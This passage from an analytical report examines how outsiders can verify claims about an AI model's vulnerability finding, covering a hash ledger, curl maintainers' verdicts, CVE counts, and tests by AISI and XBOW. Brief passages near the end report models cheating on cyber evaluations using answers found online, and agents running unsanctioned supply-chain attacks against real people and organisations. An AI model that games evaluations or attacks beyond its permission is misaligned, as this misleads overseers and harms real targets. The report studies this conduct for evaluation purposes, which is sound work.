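- the finding's identifier, title, project and type of bug
- the version of the code and the location of the flaw
- the times of discovery and of the document's creation
- the severity ratings by Claude and the outside firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept.

Anthropic records any field it did not know or did not commit to as "null". Sealing the severity ratings is useful because outsiders can later see the ratings Claude originally gave, even if Anthropic has since revised them. Including only a hash of the proof of concept also improves on what Anthropic did in April, since it can now open the document without publishing attack code. However, the entries have no field for which model found the flaw, how many runs it took or what people contributed, so an opened entry may contain no information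 about how autonomously the model worked.

To check an entry, a reader downloads the preimage from the finding's page, computes its SHA-3-512 hash with any standard tool and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. Changing a single space would change the hash completely, so Anthropic requires the fields to be in sorted order, with no spaces between them, in UTF-8 text. The page for the FreeBSD file server flaw is ANT-2026-MVVACQKN.

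Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger. It marks retracted findings as withdrawn, and if two entries describe the same bug, it marks one as a duplicate. By November the ledger had 1,654 duplicates and, by subtraction, 419 withdrawals, which together made up 28% of its entries. Readers can't learn what most of these entries described, because an entry withdrawn or marked as a duplicate before its preimage is published shows only the hash and the date. Anthropic can also remove a preimage after publishing it, and then only people who saved a copy can check the hash.

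These rules protect fairly well against someone who seals many findings and opens a few, but less well against someone who chooses what to seal. The ledger covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and its entries correspond to only about a fifth of the candidates. If a firm rejects a candidate as a false alarm before Anthropic decides to report it, it does not need an entry. Even if the ledger contained no false alarms, readers would learn little from it about how often the model raises them.

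Anthropic could close this gap with little effort by regularly publishing a hash of its complete list of candidates. The hash would reveal nothing about any flaw, but an auditor with private access could use it to confirm that the list was unchanged before drawing a random sample from it.

### Dates

A commitment is mainly supposed to prove a date, but the date is the weakest part of the ledger. The "Date committed" column comes from Anthropic's own records, and according to a note on the dashboard, a date there can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An entry dated March may therefore contain a hash that nobody outside the company saw before August.

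Anthropic may have an innocent reason to add a new hash. For example, editing a finding's details changes the document's hash, so the edited version needs a new entry. But unless readers can tell when the new hash appeared, they can't rule out that Anthropic made the edit after the maintainer published a patch.

Anthropic has stopped overstating what the ledger does. In a copy of the May dashboard, it says the hashes can prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". In the November version, it says only that readers can check later details against the hashes. This is more accurate, because a hash doesn't prove that a flaw existed, and readers have to trust Anthropic's records for the date.

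Copies stored by someone other than Anthropic give outsiders better evidence of a hash's date than the ledger's own date column. If a hash appears in a copy of the ledger from 1 June, Anthropic had computed it by then. This kind of evidence supports the April hashes, because copies of the post dated 23 May and 17 July contain the same fifteen values. A mailing list message of 23 May, archived by Openwall (2026), also preserves the dashboard's first totals, but the quoted passage contains no hashes.

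The dashboard prints a checksum with each update, a SHA-3-512 hash of the data behind the page. If that data includes the thousands of ledger entries, a journalist or a rival company could post this one string somewhere Anthropic can't edit to establish that they all existed by that date, without copying them by hand.

Reliable dates would settle some disputes over who found a flaw first. Garrity found 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, the security company AISLE had discovered the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Claude may have found some of these flaws first, with the reports delayed in Anthropic's queue, or it may have found them after others had. An independently dated hash from before the patch would show that Anthropic already had the finding, which the date column alone can't show.

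Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May, after some famous flaws had become public. The FreeBSD flaw, for example, was public by 7 April, so no hash on the ledger can show that Anthropic knew of it before everyone else. The evidence for that has to come from FreeBSD's maintainers.

### The record of opening

A committed finding becomes evidence only when its owner reveals it, and Anthropic has been slow to do so. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day mark by 9 June without being revealed, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. He thought the following month would be the real test of whether Anthropic meant to keep its commitments.

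Anthropic did not update the ledger during that month. Its first update since the launch came on 26 August and added many entries at once, as Garrity later reported. By then all 178 findings had passed the 90-day mark and also the 135-day outer limit that Carlini and colleagues had set for the April hashes. The last of them would have reached 135 days on 23 August. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, and some maintainers may have published their own advisories, but anyone relying on the ledger would have seen none of these findings opened on time.

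Garrity also noticed that the "reveal" dates in the August update were not the days the details appeared. An outsider measuring delays therefore has to rely on stored copies to establish both when a commitment was sealed and when it was opened.

| Ledger entries | 9 June | Late August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | Not given | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| **Marked as fixed** | 27 | 202 | 217 |
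| **Withdrawn** | Not given | 245 | 419 |
| **Duplicates** | Not given | 2 | 1,654 |

The ledger's growth partly explains the small number of fixed entries in November, since many of the newer findings were not yet due for publication. The older findings are harder to excuse. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to maintainers by 22 May, and by 2 November all of those reports were at least 164 days old. Even if a third were duplicates, more than a thousand would remain, compared with 217 entries marked as fixed. Anthropic could have revealed some findings without a fix, but publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws would have attracted a lot of attention, so most of the old entries are probably still sealed.

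Even if this secrecy is justified, opening entries mainly after a fix will make the model look more accurate than it is. Maintainers don't fix false alarms, so those entries would tend to stay sealed. Anthropic could correct much of this bias by also opening reports that a maintainer has rejected, since there is no vulnerability to protect if the maintainer is right. Anthropic would have to make exceptions when it still thinks the flaw is dangerous, and it could publish the number of exceptions.

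### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing anything else, which a sealed hash can't do. For example, it could show that a flaw in FFmpeg is real by proving the statement "I know an input that makes this release of FFmpeg write outside its allotted memory", without revealing the input.

The prover runs the program on her secret input and records every step. She translates the rules of the program into a long list of equations, which all hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before and a forbidden memory access takes place. She then commits to the recorded values so that she can't change them. The sceptic sends random challenges, and the prover's answers test the equations on disguised versions of the values. If she has no input that causes a forbidden access, at least one equation must be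 false, and each round of challenges gives the sceptic another chance to catch her. A cheat who had a 50% chance of passing each round would pass forty rounds about once in a trillion attempts.

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, showed that a zero-knowledge proof can establish that real software has a flaw without revealing how to trigger it. They built a tool that turns an ordinary program into a statement suitable for such a proof, and used it on known flaws in old versions of FFmpeg and the cryptography library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Such a leak need not crash anything, so the tool labels data and tracks whether secret data reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. The technique can therefore cover flaws that don't cause crashes, but somebody has to define precisely what counts as a violation,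 and for many logic flaws that definition is in dispute.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Every instruction that the program executes adds more equations, and a browser or operating system can execute billions of instructions in a second. The FFmpeg flaw from April would require a lot of computation, because the decoder has to work through a frame with 65,536 slices before anything goes wrong. Cuéllar and colleagues reduced the computation by completing in advance any work that doesn't depend on the secret input, and by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran. Revealing this information reduces secrecy, since an attacker who knows which parts ran has less code to search.

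Attackers can learn from even a perfectly secret proof that a specific release of a program has a specific kind of flaw. That might matter a great deal for an obscure medical device, but it would matter less for FFmpeg, because Carlini and colleagues had already announced that they had many more unpatched flaws in it.

The sceptic also has to read the statement being proved carefully. A proof about Firecracker with an optional feature switched on would be valid, but it would not show that the default configuration is vulnerable. As with crashes, several proofs may concern the same bug, and reaching forbidden memory is a much weaker result than taking control. The proofs also would not show that a model found the input, because they would be equally valid if a person had found or bought it.

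For most purposes, the developer can instead give the proof of concept to an independent laboratory that runs it and publishes only the result. This takes less work than a zero-knowledge proof, requires no equations, and works for browsers and kernels, but the public has to trust the laboratory. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the effort mainly when the developer and its critics can't agree on anybody to trust, and when the flaw is a memory error in a program small enough to make the computation practical.

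## Verdicts of maintainers and the public advisory record

Maintainers who receive a vulnerability report are often its best judges. They know what their code is supposed to do, which inputs an attacker can control and which risks their documentation already warns about. They also did not make the claim, and Anthropic does not pay them for a verdict, though it does pay the outside firms that check its findings.

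This knowledge can change a severity rating considerably. Echo, a software supply chain company, examined 27 of Mythos Preview's findings that had CVE numbers, and Help Net Security reported the results. The model had rated eight of the 27 critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scorers and the maintainers assessed them. The model's rating differed from theirs in 14 cases and was higher in 13 of those.

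One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, which companies use to run automated workflows. The model rated it critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The other downgraded flaw was in the storage server MinIO. The model rated it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers finally rated it medium, because the attack requires the cluster's root credential and only lets the attacker read data. A model given only the source code can easily miss such conditions.

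Maintainers have biases too. A severe flaw embarrasses a project and may force a hurried release, so maintainers have a reason to rate it low. Some also earn their living from the software's reputation. An outsider can guard against this by checking the reason given for a rating. For example, anyone who runs Temporal can test whether the attack needs that credential.

Maintainers' overwork is harder to correct for. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, described the strain in a post archived with his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). By late May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg spent almost all his working days on them. A tired maintainer may dismiss a subtle flaw or leave a report unanswered, and outsiders can learn nothing from the lack of a reply.

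### Five reports on curl

Stenberg had no obvious reason to flatter an AI company. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, he was still complaining about worthless AI bug reports at the beginning of the year. His account of the first Mythos scan, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), became one of the most cited verdicts on the model.

The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project had offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview as part of Glasswing. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access, whom Stenberg does not name, ran the scan for him instead. The resulting report, dated 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", though at that point the only confirmation came from the model itself.

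After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five as a vulnerability, of low severity. The team considered another a plain bug. It judged the other three false alarms because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The scan also found about twenty bugs that the model did not label as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with hardly any false alarms.

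Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more or subtler flaws than other AI tools. Tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But those tools went first and had easier bugs to find, as Stenberg acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview is better than they are.

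One acceptance out of five is also very little evidence of how often the model is right. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. If half of the model's reports described real vulnerabilities, a maintainer who received five reports would still find at most one real vulnerability about 19% of the time. These calculations treat the five reports as a random sample, but they all came from a single scan of one unusually well-tested project.

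Even five reports can be evidence against a very high rate. If 94% of the model's reports described real bugs, three or more false alarms out of five would occur only about once in 500 such scans. However, a firm hired by Anthropic might not have rejected those three reports, because they described actual shortcomings and Anthropic's definition of a valid finding includes real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity cited the curl result when he questioned the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but it only weakly supports his doubts unless the two reviewers applied the same standard.

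### Forty-five reports from OSS Scanner

A larger test came in November, after a fellow maintainer of Stenberg's enrolled curl in OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Anthropic runs the scanner on its own machines and emails the results. No human reviews the reports before they go out (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026).

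The exact model behind the curl reports is uncertain. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic as saying that its "strongest models (including Claude Mythos)" generate the reports, which could mean Mythos Preview, a later Mythos model or several models working together. The result is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's service in November but weaker evidence about the model it announced in April.

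| | May scan | November scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Who ran it** | An unnamed person with access | Anthropic |
| **Model** | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's "strongest models" |
| **Reported vulnerabilities** | 5 | 45 |
| **Accepted by curl** | 1, of low severity | 5, all of low severity |
| **Plain bugs** | 1 | 36 |
| **Not bugs** | 3 | 3 |
| **Completely wrong** | None | 1 |

The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 low severity and one medium, so the disagreement was mostly about whether a bug was harmless or a minor vulnerability. The one completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

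Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also complained about their length. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long explanation and write the fix. Many of the bugs were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them.

The most serious flaw the scanner is known to have found in curl is also not among the 45 reports. On 15 September, before the public launch, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a memory error in how curl handles certain uploads. A malicious server could in principle use the error to run its own code on the victim's machine. Curl's team confirmed the error within hours, rated its severity high, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third flaw the project had rated high since 2021. Stenberg considers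 a successful attack unlikely, since many conditions would have to be met at once and the usual result would be a crash, but he praised the report and its accompanying demonstration.

This finding makes the May scan look less representative of what Anthropic's models can do. According to its report, that scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities and covered HTTP/2, the protocol involved in the September flaw. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the first scan missed it. The difference could come from the model, the scaffold, the time spent or luck.

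### How 94% and 11% can both be correct

Curl accepted 11% of the scanner's reports as vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. Both figures could be accurate, because curl's own verdicts produce very different rates depending on which reports count as successes.

| What counts as a success | Reports out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
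| **The report identifies a real problem in the code** | 41 | 91% |
| **Curl accepts it as a vulnerability** | 5 | 11% |
| **Curl rates it medium or higher** | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's definition is closest to the first row. With only 45 reports, the 95% confidence interval for that row runs from about 79% to 98%, which includes the firms' 94.2%. The firms would probably have rejected some of the 36 plain bugs as unrelated to security, but nobody knows how many. Their rate for the same 45 reports could therefore have been well below 91%, though presumably well above 11%.

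The firms also review different material, starting with findings that look severe. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a machine is much easier to recognise as a vulnerability than one that needs an unusual combination of settings. Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. According to Help Net Security, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid, so 99% were real and 88% were worth reporting. No comparable check exists for low-severity findings across many projects.

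The curl team has also been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, because AI tools keep producing bizarre sequences of commands that no real application would use. Plain bugs made up about 43% of the reports it received earlier in 2026 and 80% of the reports from the scanner. Some of that increase may come from the stricter requirements. The team could find out how much by reassessing a few dozen of the earlier reports under the current rules.

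Borderline verdicts can change within a few days. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Stenberg had accepted six of the 34 reports in the interim count. The final count was five out of 45, so if the interim count was right, the team later changed its mind about at least one. An acceptance rate based on so few borderline cases shouldn't be quoted to the nearest percentage point.

Curl's verdicts are unusually easy to check. Since 26 October the project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, so all 45 reports are on GitHub, where anyone can read them and dispute the team's assessment. Curl assigns CVE numbers for its own flaws and could otherwise refuse them quietly. The CVE programme also has an appeals process that lets someone else issue a number if a project has wrongly denied one. Stenberg admits that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the published flaws, which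 is why curl still keeps high and critical ones private.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was more positive about Anthropic's reports, saying that they were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people", even when they were raw model output. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. Arapov gave no numbers, and his praise does not contradict curl's experience, since a report can be well written even if the bug it describes is harmless.

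Which rate to use depends on what the reader wants to decide. A project that wants all its bugs fixed can expect most of the scanner's reports to be useful, if curl is typical. A project that only has time for vulnerabilities might have to read nine reports for each one it accepts. Neither rate helps a government worried about attacks much, because a single severe flaw could matter more than hundreds of harmless bugs.

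### Firefox, Cloudflare and XBOW

Mozilla's result is more favourable to Mythos Preview and involves much larger numbers. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Mozilla knows its browser better than any contractor, and its own engineers had to spend time on the fixes. Firefox's source code is public, so an outsider can look for the changes. The number is strong evidence that the model can find many real flaws in a large, heavily tested program.

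The figure can't be used to estimate precision, because Anthropic's announcement omits how many candidates Mozilla examined and rejected. The announcement also has no breakdown by severity. The count could depend heavily on what Mozilla calls a vulnerability, since curl's team classed 36 of 41 real problems as harmless rather than as vulnerabilities.

Anthropic says that Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with the newer model as were found in Firefox 148 with the older one, Opus 4.6. The CVE database contains 22 Firefox records from 24 February that credit Anthropic staff using Claude, which would fit that ratio. If these records are the baseline, the searchers changed along with the model, from an outside team at Anthropic to Mozilla itself. Some of the increase may therefore come from better access, more computing time or greater effort.

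Outsiders can check less in Cloudflare's case, because the company's 2,000 bugs were in its own critical systems and Anthropic's announcement gives no number of fixes. Cloudflare's judgement deserves some weight, since false alarms would waste its own engineers' time. But "bugs" can include flaws that are not vulnerabilities. If the curl ratio applied, most of the 1,600 rated below high would be flaws of that kind, and outsiders cannot check whether they are.

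XBOW's record includes a breakdown of the failures, which both of these lack. The startup's automated system had reached the top of the American ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive vulnerability reports and often pay for them. In June 2025 XBOW described the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports. The companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted around 300 more. They had marked a little over 200 reports as duplicates, about the same number as "informative", meaning that no action was needed, and 36 as not applicable. The rest were still awaiting a verdict.

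About 49% of the reports with a verdict therefore described flaws that the recipients accepted as new. Adding the duplicates, which were presumably real but already known, raises the share to about 72%. XBOW's staff reviewed reports before submitting them, so neither figure measures the precision of the unaided system. Some companies also label a report "informative" when it describes a real flaw in a product that their programme doesn't cover.

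The recipients had no stake in XBOW's success and often had to pay for valid reports, so they had good reason to reject bad ones. Outsiders still had to rely on XBOW for the totals, because most of the individual reports are private. But inventing those totals would have been risky, because HackerOne and hundreds of customers could have contradicted the company.

### Building a count from public records

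An outsider who trusts nobody's totals can build a separate count from CVE records, security advisories and patches. The work goes roughly as follows.

1. Search the CVE database and GitHub's advisories for records that credit the developer, its staff or its contractors.
2. Remove records about flaws in the developer's own products.
3. Read each project's advisory for the severity, the affected versions and the name of the finder.
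4. Find the patch and compare its date with the date of the developer's report.
5. Combine records that describe the same flaw, and separate flaws that share a record.
6. Compare the result with the developer's own list and investigate whatever is missing from either.

VulnCheck tried the first steps in April and found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's tools or in software connected to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, and 28 of those concerned flaws in Firefox. VulnCheck could explicitly tie only one record, for the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, to Glasswing.

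That single record was a poor measure of what Mythos Preview had found, because the count was made barely a week after the announcement, when most of the findings were still secret. By November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. Even a project that acts quickly publishes after a delay. Curl confirmed its high-severity flaw on 15 September but published the details only on 14 October, when the fixed version was ready.

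Some fixed flaws never get a CVE number. Anthropic's April announcement mentioned the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws without CVE numbers, and VulnCheck thought they were still under embargo. But Carlini and colleagues had already described both in detail, and both had patches. Neither project appears among the 95 public CVE records on the November dashboard, so a count of those records would miss two of Anthropic's best-known examples.

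Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, and 65 of those had public advisories. Anthropic has Claude scan for these unannounced fixes and says it probably misses some. An outsider could do the same on open-source code, but would first need to know which flaw to look for.

Counting patches solves this problem but creates another. Maintainers also fix harmless bugs, so a patch is good evidence that the code needed changing but much weaker evidence that an attacker could have used the flaw. When Stenberg wrote his November post, the curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems the scanner had reported. An auditor who counted patches would credit Anthropic with about 30 successes, while one who counted accepted vulnerabilities would credit it with five.

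The developer's own list can also be incomplete. The November dashboard contains no CVE record for curl, although the high-severity flaw had been public for almost three weeks. Anthropic may keep the scanner's findings separate, or it may have been waiting out the 45 days it usually allows after a patch. The list is also concentrated in a few projects, with 37 of the 95 records coming from the cryptography library wolfSSL, the remote desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. This concentration reflects which projects publish advisories promptly as much as where the model finds the most flaws.

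Even a complete list would not have one record per flaw. Four of Anthropic's findings have two CVE numbers each, including a FreeBSD attack that combined two separate errors. The dashboard also links each of three FreeRDP advisories to the same three findings. Anthropic's internal numbers are no more reliable for counting flaws. According to Garrity, in June the ledger listed a flaw in the publishing software Ghost as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but the November dashboard lists the same CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP.

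These problems help explain why Anthropic's lists disagreed in August. Garrity counted 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in the separate CVE list. He also counted 77 GitHub advisories in the ledger but 49 in the separate advisory list. He suspected that Anthropic had let an AI compile the data without enough review. That is possible, but updating the lists at different times or under different publication rules would produce similar gaps.

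Credits are also unreliable because each organisation that issues CVE numbers fills in the credit field in its own way. The Firefox records list seven Anthropic employees "using Claude" but don't specify a model, while one wolfSSL record lists Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic without mentioning Claude. Several others credit Calif.io, an independent security firm, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", so both organisations could count them. VulnCheck attributed ten of the 40 records to this partnership, but its table shows nine, apparently because VulnCheck also counted the flaw credited to Carlini.

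Curl's advisories are better organised. A record in curl's vulnerability database lists Joshua Rogers of AISLE as the finder and Stenberg as the developer of the fix. If every project recorded these roles, outsiders could at least tell who found a flaw and who fixed it. A field naming the AI model used would also help, although maintainers would usually have to take the reporter's word for it.

### Flaws that somebody else found first

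The date of a patch can show that a report came too late to matter, as with the 18 flaws in the August ledger that Garrity counted as already patched. In June he cited the Temporal flaw, which the model had rated critical and the maintainers rated low.

Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that appeared after Anthropic sent its report. Under that rule, none of the 18 should count towards its patch total. If all 18 are among the 202 findings that the August ledger marked as fixed, about 9% of those fixes happened without Anthropic's help. In the remaining cases, the order of events is weak evidence that the report led to the patch, since the maintainer might have been about to release one anyway.

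The only OpenSSL record in VulnCheck's April table, CVE-2026-28386, probably describes the flaw that AISLE found first. It credits two researchers from AISLE and one from Anthropic. A search for Anthropic's name therefore includes it among the company's 40 flaws, and a search for AISLE would count it again.

A rediscovered flaw is still some evidence of ability. Two separate groups are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw, so AISLE's work confirms that Anthropic's finding was real, provided that Anthropic hadn't already seen the fix. But AISLE's work is also evidence against the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaw. It makes Anthropic's report less useful in practice too, because OpenSSL's users would have received the fix anyway.

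Such collisions will probably become more common. Stenberg says everyone who has reported a vulnerability to curl in recent months has used AI to some extent. As soon as curl announces a group of fixes, researchers give them to their models to look for similar mistakes. Anthropic's long queue makes the problem worse, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will report it first.

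Overlap between searches can still give a rough estimate of recall, which outsiders normally cannot calculate. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws in a program, a separate search finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The first search caught 10 of the 30 flaws that the second one found, so its recall may be about a third. That would put the total at around 120 flaws (40 × 30 / 10).

The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the other search. Tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large, the estimated recall too high and the estimated total too low. Both searches would also have to cover the same version of the code, and both lists would have to include findings the developers had not yet published.

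## Tests by outsiders with access to the model

Maintainers can judge only the reports that reach them. An outsider with access to the model can pick the tasks, watch it work and count the failures, so readers need not wonder whether the developer showed only its best runs. The developer still decides who gets access, though, and usually which version of the model they get. Five questions help to establish how independent such a test is:

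- Who chose the tasks? A developer can steer a tester towards tasks its model does well.
- Which version of the model did the tester use, and were its safeguards on? A model that refuses to attack looks harmless, even if someone who got past the refusals could do great damage with it.
- Who paid for the testers' work and the computing time?
- What may the tester publish? A favourable result means less if the tester had no right to publish an unfavourable one.
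- Did the developer review the text, and could it take anything out?

The UK's AISI and the startup XBOW each tested Mythos Preview on tasks they had chosen themselves and published the results. Neither organization says what it had agreed with Anthropic about publication, whether Anthropic reviewed the text, who paid for the use of the model, or whether the safeguards were on.

### AISI's simulated networks

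AISI described its first results in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It began with capture-the-flag puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved the expert-level ones 73% of the time. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

Such puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

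The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps used to compute that average. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the runs that Mythos Preview completed.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table also includes AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The zeros come from Epoch AI. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate.

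| | Mythos Preview, April test | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **Interval for The Last Ones** | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% | 7% to 65% |
| **Cooling Tower** | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, two models that both had a 50% chance of success per attempt would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The rise from three successes to six is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer version is better. The Cooling Tower result also favors the newer version, which makes a real improvement more likely. The April failure on Cooling Tower is little evidence of how well the model can attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

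Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can sometimes complete the attack. Even if its true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, however, somebody might notice one of the failed attempts.

AISI's test networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it is inside, but AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

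AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt may have made the model look weaker than it is. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. It is impossible to say whether this outweighs the lack of defenders in these tests, since AISI had not yet tested the model on defended networks.

Differences between versions of Mythos Preview also explain part of the dispute over whether GPT-5.5 was as capable. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 tied with the first version of Mythos Preview and did worse than the newer one. Epoch AI says that Glasswing participants received a different version in April from the early one, and thinks that some people who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the early version. Those people could have read the results correctly and still been wrong about the model that Anthropic's partners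 were using.

AISI's shorter tasks can no longer measure the best models well. AISI uses them to estimate how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. But Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For most of the tasks, the human time is also an expert's estimate rather than a measurement. The results are therefore better evidence that AISI needs harder tasks than of how far ahead the model is.

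Outside testers also have to watch for models that cheat. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reviewed transcripts of models attempting the 40 Cybench challenges and found that GPT-5 had solved three, and OpenAI's o3 one, with the help of answers found online. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI does not discuss cheating in its two accounts of Mythos Preview, so readers can't tell whether it affected any of the model's successes.

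### American testing and later models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the standards agency NIST. It has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its job is to set up voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. The center does not appear to have published a report on Mythos Preview.

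The most relevant public result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model. The two institutes disabled the safeguards of the American models they used for comparison to measure those models' full capabilities. The strongest American models reached arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Anthropic had reported 21 for Mythos Preview in May. The similarity is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's figure, but an average over several models can't confirm any one model's score.

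By then, finishing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. Four publicly released closed models had done it, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 had done it in 1 of 10. UK AISI and CAISI add to AISI's own list of reservations that the network contains a deliberate route for the attacker. A real network may have no such route, and an attacker can't know in advance whether it does.

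Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, has been tested on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks designed by the security lab Irregular. It completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, according to figures Epoch AI took from Anthropic's launch post. Irregular designed the test, but Anthropic published the scores, so the test lacks one of the main advantages of AISI's work.

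AISI's later work on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra is partly about what the models do without permission. In September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on. AISI also disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, and in October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. The usual objection that a simulated network is too easy doesn't apply to incidents involving real targets. But these incidents are evidence of what a model is inclined to do, and a success rate can't be calculated from a single incident.

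### XBOW's test

Ziegler (2026) writes in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Anthropic invited XBOW to assess the model about a month before the April announcement. XBOW sells automated penetration tests, in which its software attacks a customer's live website to find weaknesses. The software runs on models from companies such as Anthropic, so XBOW has reason to stay on good terms with them. It also gains if readers conclude that a powerful model still needs a product like its own.

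XBOW's main benchmark uses open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities, each kept at the vulnerable version. XBOW's system gets 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it demonstrates a working exploit. The system missed 42% fewer flaws with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models had the source code.

A 42% cut in misses can increase discoveries by much less than 42%, depending on how many flaws were missed before. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 flaws out of 100, the cut would raise the number found from 50 to 71, a 42% increase. If it had missed only 10, the number found would rise from 90 to about 94, an increase of about 5%.

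Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW compared the two models by number of actions. That would be consistent with XBOW having tested the early version, although XBOW does not say which version it used.

Ziegler also credits the model with "absolutely unprecedented precision" token for token, which Anthropic quoted in its May update. The phrase refers to XBOW's plot of the odds of finding a flaw (the hit rate divided by the miss rate) against the number of tokens the model wrote, not to the share of reports that are real. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19, so differences near the top of the scale look large.

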